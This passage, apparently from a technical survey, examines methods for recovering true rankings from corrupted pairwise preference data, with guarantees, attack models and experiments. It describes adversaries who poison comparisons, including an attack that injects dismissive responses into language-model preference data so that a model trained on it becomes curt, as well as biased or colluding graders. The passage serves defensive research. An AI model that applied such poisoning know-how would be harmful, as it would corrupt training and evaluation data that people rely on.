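The theorem establishes when the true scores are identifiable but doesn't provide a practical way to find them. Checking every cut is infeasible for even moderately large sets, since 50 items have about 560 trillion cuts. One could instead look for the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons, but Osting, Darbon and Osher point out in *Statistical Ranking Using the ℓ1-Norm on Graphs* that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

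They minimise the sum of absolute errors instead, which is a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints) and can be solved by fast methods. For large datasets, their algorithm repeatedly lets each score rise by a fixed step, fall by that step or stay the same, and finds the best combination of moves by solving a minimum-cut problem. When no combination reduces the error, it halves the step. Minimising absolute error tends to concentrate the error on a few comparisons. In a ranking of 218 tennis players, least absolute error fitted 260 comparisons almost perfectly, while least squares fitted none that closely.

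With exact win rates, this fit always recovers the true scores if the cut condition holds. The margin of each pair is its log odds. Changing each item's true log score by some amount $h_i$ adds $|h_i - h_j|$ to the error on every honest pair and removes at most $|h_i - h_j|$ from the error on a corrupted one. When the items are sorted by $h$, $|h_i - h_j|$ is the sum of the gaps between items $i$ and $j$. Each gap divides the items into two groups, and more honest pairs than corrupted ones span it. The change therefore adds more error than it removes, so no other scores fit as well as the true ones.

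No method can guarantee recovery once the cut condition fails, so the fitting method did not cause the failure in the four-response example. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm exists for every graph that meets the condition. The argument above shows that one does when the win rates are exact. *Message Passing Least Squares Framework and its Application to Rotation Synchronization* (2020) describes a 2017 guarantee for a version of this fit that repeatedly reweights least squares. That guarantee also depends on the graph's structure.

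### One quarter of each item's comparisons

As with the spillover condition, nobody can check the cut condition directly on real data. For random designs, Agarwal and colleagues replace it with a limit on each item.

In an Erdős-Rényi comparison graph with $n$ items and comparison chance $p$, each item has about $np$ comparisons. If the smaller side of a cut contains $s$ items, about $s(n-s)p$ comparisons cross it, which is at least $snp/2$. An attacker who can change at most a share $\gamma$ of each item's comparisons can corrupt at most $\gamma snp$ of these. Honest comparisons keep their majority as long as

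$$\gamma snp < \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{snp}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma < \frac{1}{4}.$$

An adversary who can corrupt more than a quarter of each item's comparisons can make the scores impossible to recover. The adversary divides the items into two equal groups, so that about half of each item's comparisons are with the other group, and rewrites slightly more than half of those. If the adversary picks them at random, no item has much more than a quarter of its comparisons corrupted. The threshold is sharp for large random graphs with at least a large multiple of $\log n$ comparisons per item.

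The one quarter refers to each item's comparisons, not the whole dataset. If 100 models are all compared with one another, an attacker who wants to move one model's score needs to control 50 of its 99 pairs, or about 1% of the 4,950 pairs in the data.

The rule also depends on the random design. If two large groups of items have few comparisons between them, an attacker can break the cut condition by corrupting only a small share of each item's comparisons.

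The one-quarter limit provides a quick test for a proposed set of scores. If the attacker corrupts less than a quarter of each item's comparisons, only the true scores agree with more than three-quarters of the comparisons for every item. Agreement with a simple majority would be weak evidence, because false scores can match the half of an item's comparisons that are within its own group, plus the nearly one quarter that the attacker rewrote.

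### Filtering out inconsistent loops

Real win rates come from a finite number of repeats, so even honest pairs are slightly off. Agarwal and colleagues designed a filter with a proof that covers this case. For an honest pair, the odds $p_{uv}/p_{vu}$ equal the score ratio $w_u/w_v$. Around a loop of $l$ honest pairs the scores cancel, and the odds multiply to 1:

$$\frac{p_{12}}{p_{21}}\cdot\frac{p_{23}}{p_{32}}\cdots\frac{p_{l1}}{p_{1l}} = 1.$$

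Taking logarithms gives the earlier rule that consistent margins around a loop add up to zero. If the product is far from 1, at least one pair in the loop is corrupted. A product of 1 doesn't prove that the loop is free of corruption, because false win rates can be consistent with one another.

The filter has four steps.

1. Find the inconsistent loops among all those with at most $4 + \log n/\log(np)$ pairs. To allow for noise, a loop counts as inconsistent only if its product falls outside the range from $\frac{1-(2l-1)\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ to $\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-(2l-1)\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon = (1+b)\sqrt{\log n/L}$, and $b$ is an upper bound on the ratio between the highest and lowest scores.
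2. Give each pair $e$ a suspicion $x(e)$ between 0 and 1. A linear program minimises the total suspicion, subject to two rules. The suspicions in every inconsistent loop must add up to at least 1, and those on any one item's pairs must average no more than $\log(np)/(125\log n)$.
3. Delete every pair whose suspicion is at least $\log(np)/(5\log n)$.
4. Estimate scores from the remaining pairs by spectral ranking. Imagine a walker who stands on an item, picks one of its remaining opponents at random, and moves there with probability equal to that opponent's win rate against the current item. The share of time that the walker spends on an item over a long walk, divided by the item's number of remaining opponents, is proportional to its score.

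In the four-response example, the limit on each item must be dropped, because it would not allow even one of an item's three comparisons to be corrupted. Without the limit, the filter handles the single flip correctly. Every inconsistent loop contains A − D, so the optimal solution assigns a suspicion of 1 to that comparison and 0 to the rest. After the coordinated attack, every inconsistent loop contains A − B, so the filter deletes that comparison even though it is honest.

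The thresholds are easiest to follow when raters compare every pair. In that case, the filter considers loops of up to five pairs and deletes pairs with a suspicion of at least 1/5. Suppose a badly corrupted pair survived, and a path of at most four surviving honest pairs also joined its two items. Together they would form an inconsistent loop of at most five pairs, each with a suspicion below 1/5, so their total suspicion would be less than 1, which violates the linear program's constraints.

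We still need to show that such a path exists. The average suspicion across each item's pairs is at most 1/125, so at most 4% of those pairs can reach 1/5, and the filter deletes no more than that. The attacker corrupts or removes at most another 0.8%, for a total of at most 4.8%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a large random graph almost certainly keeps a short path between every two items even if each item loses up to 5% of its pairs.

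*Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (Lerman and Shi, 2019) also uses loops, but it estimates how corrupted each measurement is instead of solving a linear program. The algorithm alternates between judging measurements by the loops they belong to and judging loops by the measurements they contain. It applies to quantities with a bounded range, such as camera rotations, so the proofs don't directly cover scores. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, the proofs require that, in at least three-quarters of the short loops through each measurement, all the other measurements are correct. If the loops are triangles and the corruption is placed at random, about 13% of measurements can be wrong, because the other two measurements in a triangle are then both correct with probability $0.87^2 \approx 0.75$.

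Lerman and Shi also prove a much stronger result for random errors. If every corrupted measurement takes an independent random value, their algorithm can recover the truth at any corruption rate below 100%, given enough data. Independent random errors almost never agree on a false answer, so even a minority of uncorrupted measurements stands out.

### How the filter did in tests

Agarwal and colleagues tested the filter against the two-group attack at corruption rates from 5% to 25% per item, averaging 50 trials at each rate. The synthetic test used 50 items with random scores, each compared with about eight others. The attacker pushed the combined score of a random half of the items down to 2% of the total.

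The experiments compared the filter with two standard methods for fitting the Bradley-Terry model: spectral ranking without the filter, and David Hunter's maximum likelihood algorithm. The errors of both methods grew steadily with the corruption rate. The filter's error stayed about the same until the rate became large, when some corrupted pairs began to pass the filter. The results were similar for a weaker attacker, who could only add random pairs with win rates drawn from a different set of scores.

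Tests on real preferences gave similar results. Agarwal and colleagues used two collections of complete rankings, Sushi (16 items) and Irish (12 items), which let them calculate a win rate for every pair. They kept a random sample of about 30% of the pairs and added corrupted ones. The standard methods made large errors even at low corruption rates, while the filtered estimates stayed close to those from clean data.

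Two things limit what these results show. First, nobody knows the true scores in real data, so the researchers used the output of spectral ranking on clean data as the truth. The test therefore measures whether the filter undoes an artificial attack, and can't show whether the original scores were right. Second, both methods used for comparison were designed for uncorrupted data. The researchers didn't include least absolute error, which would have been harder to beat.

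Agarwal and colleagues chose the Sushi and Irish datasets after first considering GIF and YouTube, two datasets from earlier ranking research. GIF and YouTube both contained cuts where corrupting a single pair would break the majority condition, which means that at most two pairs crossed each of those cuts. An attacker who controlled one of those pairs could have made the true scores unidentifiable for any algorithm. Complete rankings avoid this weakness because they provide a comparison for every pair, but few safety datasets have that coverage.

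### How far the proof reaches

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the test results. It requires that the attacker corrupt no more than a share

$$\gamma \le \frac{\log(np)}{125 \log n}$$

of any item's comparisons. Even when raters compare every pair, this is only 1/125, or 0.8%. An item needs at least 125 comparisons before the guarantee allows one of them to be corrupted. With 50 items, each has at most 49, so the guarantee covers no corruption at all. In sparser graphs the tolerated share is smaller still, because the loops that expose a corrupted pair are longer.

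The noise allowance is just as demanding. The filter is guaranteed to delete only pairs whose reported win rate differs from the true one by more than

$$4\left(4 + \frac{\log n}{\log(np)}\right)(1+b)\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{L}}.$$

For 50 items, with every pair compared and no score more than twice another ($b = 2$), this threshold is $60\sqrt{\log 50/L}$. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty until $L$ exceeds roughly 14,000 repeats per pair, or about 17 million comparisons in total.

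Agarwal and colleagues did not optimise these constants, and the synthetic test succeeded with about 1,600 repeats per pair and corruption far above 0.8%. But the test can't have used the published limit on each item's suspicions. With about eight comparisons per item, that limit would hold an item's total suspicion to roughly 0.03. No loop could then reach the required total of 1, so a single inconsistent loop would leave the linear program without a solution. Anyone who applies the filter to a dataset of this size has to loosen the limit, so the proof no longer applies.

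When the guarantee holds, the total error in the estimated scores is at most a constant times $b^2 \log b\,\sqrt{\log n/L}$. As $L$ grows, this bound shrinks at the same rate as the error of the best known methods for uncorrupted data.

Computing time is another obstacle. The bound on it grows with the sixth power of the average number of comparisons per item, because dense graphs contain so many loops. If every pair among fifty items has been compared, the graph contains about 26 million loops of three to five pairs. Sparser graphs take less time to process but tolerate less corruption.

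### Separating scores from corruption with a low-rank matrix

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses a different test of consistency, designed for language-model preference data. It puts the win probabilities in a matrix with one row and one column per response, and replaces each probability $p$ with its log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the entry for responses $i$ and $j$ is then $u_i - u_j$.

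Such a matrix has rank 2, which means that one can build every row from the same two lists of numbers, here the list of scores and a list of ones. Isolated corrupted entries usually break the pattern and raise the rank. Nguyen and colleagues therefore write the observed matrix as

$$M = L + S, \qquad \text{rank}(L) \le 2, \qquad \text{at most } d \text{ non-zero entries in each row and column of } S,$$

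where $L$ now stands for the clean log odds and $S$ for the corruption. They separate the two with robust principal component analysis. The algorithm finds a low-rank matrix close to the data, treats the largest leftovers as corruption, removes them and repeats. The non-zero entries of $S$ are the suspect comparisons. To produce a ranking, the method turns $L$ back into probabilities and counts how many other responses each one beats more than half the time.

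If some pairs are missing, CURATRON first fills them in by matrix completion, which looks for a low-rank matrix that matches the observed entries. (RORATRON is the version for complete data.) Filling the gaps first is a weakness because the corrupted entries are still present and can distort the filled-in values.

Requiring the matrix to have rank 2 is also weaker than requiring the margins to be differences between scores. Four responses are too few for the method to work. After the single flip of A − D, changing any one of the six comparisons by the right amount would restore rank 2, so the rank gives no reason to suspect A − D more than the others. Checking the loops that contain A − D does give a reason, because that check requires the margins to be differences between scores.

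### What CURATRON's guarantee allows

Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as tolerating up to $O(n)$ corrupted comparisons per response, which means a fixed share of them. This sounds generous, but the share is tiny. For rank 2, their condition is

$$d < \frac{n}{1024\,\mu^2},$$

where $\mu$ measures how unevenly the structure of the clean matrix is spread over the responses. It is never below 1, and a few responses with extreme scores make it larger.

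The paper's formula for $\mu$ under the Bradley-Terry model contains a factor $\sqrt{n/2}$. Taken literally, this factor cancels the $n$ in the condition. The limit is then 1/512 of a corrupted comparison per response, so the guarantee covers none. For evenly spread scores, calculating $\mu$ from its definition instead gives a $\mu^2$ of about 2, which raises the limit to $n/2048$, or 0.05% of each response's comparisons. A dataset would still need more than 2,048 responses, all compared with one another, before the guarantee covered one corrupted comparison per response.

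The claim is compatible with the cut condition on either reading. A fixed share of $n$ can be a share of any size. When every pair is compared, no method can guarantee recovery if the attacker controls more than about a quarter of each response's comparisons, and the CURATRON limit is hundreds of times lower than that.

When pairs are missing, the guarantee is weaker still. It covers only corruptions whose size is at most a constant times

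$$\Delta_w\,\frac{\log n}{n},$$

where $\Delta_w$ is the smallest gap between any two scores. For 500 responses, $\log n/n$ is about 0.012, so unless the constant is large, even a change equal to a tenth of the smallest gap would be too big. A flipped preference is usually far bigger than that. The theorem also requires the number of repeats per pair to grow with the fourth power of the number of responses. It gives almost no assurance about the case that Nguyen and colleagues call likely in large crowdsourced projects, where data are both incomplete and corrupted.

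### CURATRON in simulations and on language-model data

The simulations, like those for the loop filter, tested conditions well beyond those the proof covers. Nguyen and colleagues generated scores for 500 responses and corrupted randomly chosen comparisons by shifting the log odds up or down by between 5 and 10. In one series they corrupted about 100 comparisons per response, or 20%, and varied the spread of the scores. Averaged over five runs, RORATRON's error stayed low and was lower than that of maximum likelihood, win counting and a spectral method in every setting.

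Corruption of this kind is unusually easy to find, because a shift of 5 turns an even match into one that the favoured response wins more than 99% of the time. The simulation also provides little evidence about sabotage, because its errors have random signs. The same limitation applies to the random flips used to test sparse regression.

For a test on language-model data, Nguyen and colleagues took 15 responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these scores into a win probability for each of the 105 pairs. They then deleted or corrupted some of the probabilities at random. The table gives the approximate error in the reconstructed matrix, relative to the size of the original.

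| Missing pairs | Corrupted pairs | Artificial responses added | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 70% | 0% | 15 | 0% |
| 0% | 40% | 15 | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 15 | 2% |

The last three rows add 15 imaginary responses, blank or nonsensical, which lose to every real response by a fixed margin. Recovery at 40% corruption is consistent with the one-quarter limit because the corruption is random and the attacker doesn't touch the added comparisons. Each real response has 14 comparisons with other real ones, of which about 5.6 are corrupted, and 15 clean comparisons with imaginary ones, so only about 19% of its comparisons are corrupted.

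Nguyen and colleagues also tried a more deliberate attack on responses by 34 models to the 80 prompts in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The scores again came from GPT-4 ratings. The attacker added five dismissive responses to each prompt, such as one refusing to spend time on the question. Each added response beat a random 45% of the existing responses at least 70% of the time, and its results against the others were based on an average score. The attacker also lowered the win rates of the best genuine responses.

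The researchers then trained a small language model on preferences from each version of the data and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20 | 0.44 |
| Corrupted | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recovered by RORATRON | 10.84 | 0.53 |

Training on the corrupted data made the model's answers curt and about a tenth as long as before. Training on the recovered data undid this damage, which is a more practical test than matrix error. But the method could pass this test by moving the dismissive responses down to the middle of the ranking, without identifying them as bad, because the training pairs used only the top three responses to each prompt as good examples. The recovered data also did better than the original data, by more than the standard errors can explain. The method may have changed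 more than the corruption, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

Before cleaning the data, Nguyen and colleagues check whether each matrix has a rank close to 2. All 80 corrupted matrices failed. The clean ones passed, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had built them from scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Win rates from real raters contain sampling noise, so their matrices almost never have a rank of exactly 2. An evaluator would need to decide how large a departure is suspicious. The check also misses an attacker who rewrites every comparison between two groups to fit a new set of scores, because the matrix still has rank 2.

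## Estimating which raters and graders to trust

Checks on loops and matrix rank don't account for who made each comparison, but wrong labels often come in groups from the same source. A bored rater clicks through a whole batch, a grader biased towards apologies has that bias in every comparison, and a few workers produced most of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found.

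A rater's whole record is much stronger evidence than any single label. Suppose careful raters match the consensus on 80% of items. One mismatch means little, because careful raters mismatch on one item in five. But a rater who matches the consensus on only 50 of 100 items is 7.5 standard deviations below the 80 matches expected from a careful rater.

### Dawid-Skene estimation

The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. It starts with a guess at the labels and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their votes with that guess. It then uses the error rates to weight the votes and re-estimate the labels, and repeats both steps.

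1. Guess the true label of each response, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Estimate how often each rater marks a safe response unsafe and an unsafe response safe, and what share $p$ of responses is unsafe.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

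Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $y_r$ is the label from rater $r$, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{p\prod_r P(y_r \mid \text{unsafe})}{p\prod_r P(y_r \mid \text{unsafe}) + (1-p)\prod_r P(y_r \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent. The alternation is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). No round can make the observed labels less probable under the model, but the procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

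Suppose three raters label 1,000 responses, half of them unsafe. A and B are right 90% of the time and C is right 60% of the time, whether the response is safe or unsafe. On average, all three agree on 490 responses, C is the odd one out on 330, and A and B are each the odd one out on 90.

A and B appear to be right 91% of the time and C 67% when measured against the majority vote. C's figure is too high because its own votes helped decide the majority. Putting these figures into Bayes' rule gives the first-pass column below.

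| Who disagrees | Responses | Chance the majority is right, first pass | Chance after the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 490 | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| C alone | 330 | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| A alone or B alone | 180 | 67% | 60% |

Re-estimating each rater's accuracy from the first-pass probabilities gives 90.1% for A and B and 61.5% for C. The next round gives 90.0% and 60.3%, so the estimates are already close to the true values, even though the method used no ground-truth labels.

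In this example, the majority's label is always the most probable one, but the confidence in it changes. When A and B disagree, C casts the deciding vote and is right only 60% of the time, so those 180 responses are the ones to reread.

Weighting votes by rater accuracy changes some labels when weak raters outnumber strong ones. If a rater is right with probability $a$ on both kinds of response, their vote has weight $\log(a/(1-a))$, which is 2.2 for A and 0.41 for C, so one rater like A outweighs five like C. If A works with four raters like C, the majority is right 79% of the time, while the weighted vote always follows A and is right 90% of the time.

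The method needs several labels on the same items, so it suits many comparison datasets poorly. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls methods of this kind less suitable when comparisons are sparse. A Bradley-Terry model helps because it links different pairs through the items they share, so a rater can be checked against people who judged other pairs.

### Raters who sometimes guess

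Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater $r$ a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1. With probability $q_r$ the rater judges by the Bradley-Terry rule, and otherwise the rater flips a coin:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = q_r\,\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j} + (1-q_r)\,\frac{1}{2}.$$

Their method, BBQ, fits the scores and qualities by EM. If the current scores give the recorded outcome a probability $y$, the chance that the rater was really judging is

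$$h = \frac{q_r\,y}{q_r\,y + (1-q_r)/2}.$$

For a rater with $q_r = 0.8$, a vote for a 90% favourite has $h = 0.88$ and a vote against it has $h = 0.44$. The method sets the rater's new quality to roughly the average $h$ of their votes, then weights each vote by its $h$ when updating the scores. Mild priors keep a rater with few votes from getting an extreme quality estimate.

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Bayes-BT, which treats all raters alike, and Crowd-BT, an older method that also estimates rater quality. Their data included two sets of language-model comparisons, HUMAINE and MT-Bench, and several studies of image compression. In one compression study, people compared the output of 28 models, and some of the raters had passed eyesight and screen checks. The table shows how often each method picked the same winner as an official leaderboard across 10,000 resamplings of the raters.

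| Raters | Bayes-BT | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

BBQ did almost as well with all the raters as with only the screened ones. Its advantage was mostly in identifying the winner. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement over the whole ranking, was between 0.837 and 0.843 for all three methods on the unscreened data. BBQ also had no advantage over Bayes-BT when there were few raters or few comparisons from each, because there was too little evidence about quality. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells such rankings and funded the study.

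### Graders that differ in sensitivity

A model grader rarely flips a coin. It is more likely to get obvious cases right and struggle with close ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe this with a sensitivity $\gamma_k$ for each grader $k$. With $u$ as the log score,

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

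The two models differ most when one item is far better than the other. A rater with $q = 0.8$ gets such a comparison wrong 10% of the time, however large the gap, whereas a grader with low sensitivity almost always gets it right if the gap is large enough.

In a panel of eight graders, estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two items' log scores differ by 1, Kimi would pick the better one 97% of the time and the DeepSeek model 51%, so the DeepSeek model's votes provide almost no information about which item is better.

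The best evidence for the method comes from Chatbot Arena conversations that ten graders judged. Weighting the graders produced a ranking with a rank correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all graders counted equally. On the panel of eight, which had six weak graders and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, this second comparison favors weighting, because the reference was the weighted method's own ranking on the full data.

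Equal weighting also produces misleading error bars. In Xu, Tan and colleagues' simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time. More data made this worse because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

Qian and colleagues' BT-$\sigma$ uses the same idea, with $1/\sigma_k$ in place of $\gamma_k$, but takes more information from each grader. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so a grader's output can be a 0.7 probability of preferring $i$ instead of just the choice of $i$. BT-$\sigma$ fits these probabilities directly, after averaging over both orders of the two responses. It therefore works only with models whose answer probabilities are available, which in practice means open-weight ones.

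Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models on summaries, dialogue replies and search results. For the summaries, the table compares each method's ranking with human scores, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

| Method | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average the graders' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley-Terry on yes/no choices | 0.473 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
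| Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.494 |
| BT-$\sigma$ | 0.505 |
| Best single grader (Gemma-2-9B), Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.504 |

A weighted panel of eight graders barely beat its best member. The weighting is still useful because, without human labels, an evaluator wouldn't know which grader was best.

The estimated weights track a grader's self-consistency more closely than its accuracy, a weakness that matters more for safety work. On the summaries, $1/\sigma_k$ had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a grader's preferences formed cycles, but 0.72 with its agreement with people. A grader that always prefers the apologetic response is very consistent, so it would get a high weight.

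### Sensitivity and systematic preferences

A single number per grader can't describe one that is sharp on most items but always favours a particular group of models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for such preferences:

$$\log\frac{P(k \text{ prefers } i)}{P(k \text{ prefers } j)} = \gamma_k(u_i-u_j) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} c_{k\ell}\,(v_{i\ell}-v_{j\ell}).$$

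Each $\ell$ is a direction in which graders disagree. The number $v_{i\ell}$ is item $i$'s position along that direction, and $c_{k\ell}$ is how strongly grader $k$ favours items at the high end. When $r = 0$, the formula reduces to Xu, Tan and colleagues' model. To keep the two terms separate, Yu and colleagues require the $c_{k\ell}$ to sum to zero over the graders and each direction $v$ to be orthogonal to the consensus scores $u$.

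They compared this method, HJA, with the sensitivity-only model and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. One test measured how well each method predicted held-out comparisons. A harsher test added a source that always favoured one group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the genuine graders combined. The last three columns give the rank correlation between each method's rankings before and after adding this source.

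| Dataset | Held-out accuracy: HJA | Sensitivity only | Bradley-Terry | After biased source: HJA | Sensitivity only | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| In-house | 62% | 61% | 61% | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

HJA predicted better on the three public datasets, but the biased source badly degraded the results of all three methods. A correlation of 0.17 means little of the original ranking was preserved. Yu and colleagues say the method isn't meant to certify rankings from a panel that may contain adversaries.

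The extra term also helps an evaluator inspect the panel. On Chatbot Arena, one grader, GLM-4.5-Air, had both unusually high sensitivity and unusually large preferences of its own. The sensitivity-only model cannot represent those preferences, so it could make such a grader look simply excellent.

### What fixes the direction of the ranking

All these methods judge raters by their agreement with a ranking that comes from the same raters. Dawid-Skene has the same circularity. If one swaps "safe" and "unsafe" in all the inferred true labels and replaces every accuracy $a$ with $1-a$, the model fits the raters' labels exactly as well. Starting from the majority vote selects the solution in which most raters are right.

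Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that their model leaves the scale and sign of the log scores undetermined, because multiplying every log score by any non-zero number and dividing every sensitivity by the same number does not change any of the probabilities. Multiplying by −1 reverses the ranking and makes every sensitivity negative, so they exclude that solution by requiring sensitivities to be positive. BT-$\sigma$ also relies on positive $\sigma_k$ to fix the direction of its ranking. BBQ keeps $q_r$ between 0 and 1, so it can treat a rater as a guesser but not as someone who reliably picks the wrong answer.

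These rules work well against a few inverted raters. In Aczel and colleagues' unscreened data, some raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and BBQ gave them low quality scores. This discarded some information, because a rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. Crowd-BT can use such votes because it models the probability that a rater reverses the label.

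However, none of these rules protects against an inverted majority. Suppose three graders are equally sensitive and judge equally many comparisons, but two of them prefer the more harmful response because they misread the question. The inverted ranking fits two of the three graders, so a model that requires positive sensitivities will choose it and give the correct grader a sensitivity near zero.

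HJA allows negative sensitivities but requires them to sum to the number of graders, which makes the consensus the average of the graders' individual scores. In the same example, if the honest grader's scores are $s$ and the other two graders' scores are $-s$, the average is $-s/3$ and the ranking is reversed. The sensitivities are −3 for the honest grader and 3 for each of the others. If the honest grader's scores were $3s$ instead, the average would be $s/3$ and the ranking would be correct. Whether the ranking is correct or reversed therefore depends on how strongly the graders prefer one item to another, as well as on how many graders are on each side.

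Qian and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing a consistently biased majority from a correct minority requires outside information, such as a few comparisons with known answers.

### Ranking without a model of the raters

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, avoid estimating reliability altogether. For comparisons, their maximum score method, MASTER, picks the order that agrees with the most votes:

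$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i \ne j} n_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi \text{ places } i \text{ above } j\},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$ over $j$. It assumes that if $i$ truly ranks above $j$, every rater is more likely to choose $i$ than $j$. One rater may be right 51% of the time and another 99%, and their accuracy may vary from pair to pair in any way. The assumption rules out raters who reliably prefer the worse item, so it fixes the direction of the ranking by fiat.

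Finding the best order is NP-hard. Osting and colleagues avoided this problem by minimising absolute error, while Zhang and Chen look for a good order rather than the best one. They replace the yes/no indicator with a smooth curve to get a starting order, then try every rearrangement of three neighbouring items until none matches more votes. Their theory requires only an order that matches at least as many votes as the true one, and the search found one in more than 95% of their simulations.

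They simulated three kinds of rater and measured the percentage of pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

| How often raters choose the better item | Items | Bradley-Terry error | MASTER error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 55% to 95%, at random | 100 | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| | 500 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 75–85% within each half of the ranking, 65–75% between halves | 100 | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| | 500 | 5.4% | 0.3% |
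| According to the Bradley-Terry model | 100 | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| | 500 | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Bradley-Terry does badly in the middle case because it assumes that larger gaps produce clearer votes, when here they produce less clear ones. Something similar could happen in safety data if raters find it easier to compare two replies about weapons than to compare a reply about weapons with one about self-harm. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, however, ignoring it nearly doubles the error.

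MASTER gives every vote the same weight, so it is robust to careless raters only because their errors tend to cancel. Random votes add noise, but a rater who casts 1,000 votes for the same item moves it up the ranking.

### Voters who collude

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) makes worst-case assumptions about dishonest voters. Of $K$ voters, $F$ are "Byzantine", a computer science term for participants who may behave in any way. The Byzantine voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. Any pair can have a mixture of honest and dishonest votes, whereas in Agarwal and colleagues' model the attacker controlled every vote on some pairs and none on the rest.

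The usual method, Rank Centrality, is the spectral ranking that Agarwal and colleagues ran after their filter. Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of voters always choose the worse item, Rank Centrality's error doesn't vanish for some scores, however many items there are.

Their remedy is to remove suspicious voters before ranking. For each item $i$, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick $k$ voters at random and ask each of them to compare $i$ with all $d$ of its neighbours in the comparison graph. Write 1 for each vote in favour of $i$ and 0 for each vote against.
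2. Choose a plus or minus sign for each neighbour, and add up each voter's answers with those signs.
3. Find the median total. Flag every voter whose total is more than $5\delta$ from it, where $\delta = \sqrt{(Q/2)\,d\log k}$ and $Q$ is a setting of at least 1.
4. If the number of flagged voters reaches a set limit, discard their votes on item $i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all $2^d$ patterns of signs.

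Rank Centrality then uses the remaining votes. The algorithm keeps voters who are merely unusual, because a few of them can't change the result much.

The signs help detect voters whose overall count looks normal. Suppose item $i$ has 100 neighbours and honest voters prefer it half the time. A group of colluding voters always chooses $i$ over 50 particular neighbours and never over the other 50, so each colluder favours $i$ 50 times out of 100, as honest voters do on average. But with plus signs for the first 50 neighbours and minus signs for the rest, each colluder's total is 50, while honest totals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

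Trying every pattern takes too long when items have many neighbours. With $n$ items, a faster version splits the neighbours into groups of about $\log_2 n$, so each group has only about $n$ patterns.

The median is a safe reference only if most voters are honest, and the proof requires $F < K/2$. Datar and colleagues show that no algorithm can tolerate a larger share of dishonest voters, using the same exchange argument that set the limit for corrupted pairs across a cut. In this case, the dishonest half votes as honest people would if a false set of scores were true.

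As with the loop filter, the proof has little bearing on datasets of realistic size. In the example above, with 100 voters and $Q = 1$, the threshold $5\delta$ is about 76, so even the colluders with totals of 50 would pass. Datar and colleagues calculate that the fast version's threshold starts to have an effect only with more than $10^{21}$ items. In their experiments, they instead used a threshold of one plus the square root of the group size, and set the limit on flagged voters at $k/20$.

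With these settings, they simulated 200 items with 100 votes per pair. When about 30% of voters always chose the worse item, Rank Centrality's order was essentially random, with a Kendall's tau near 0. The fast algorithm did worst when all the Byzantine voters followed one arbitrary order. Even then, its error was about half that of Rank Centrality at every share of Byzantine voters they tried.

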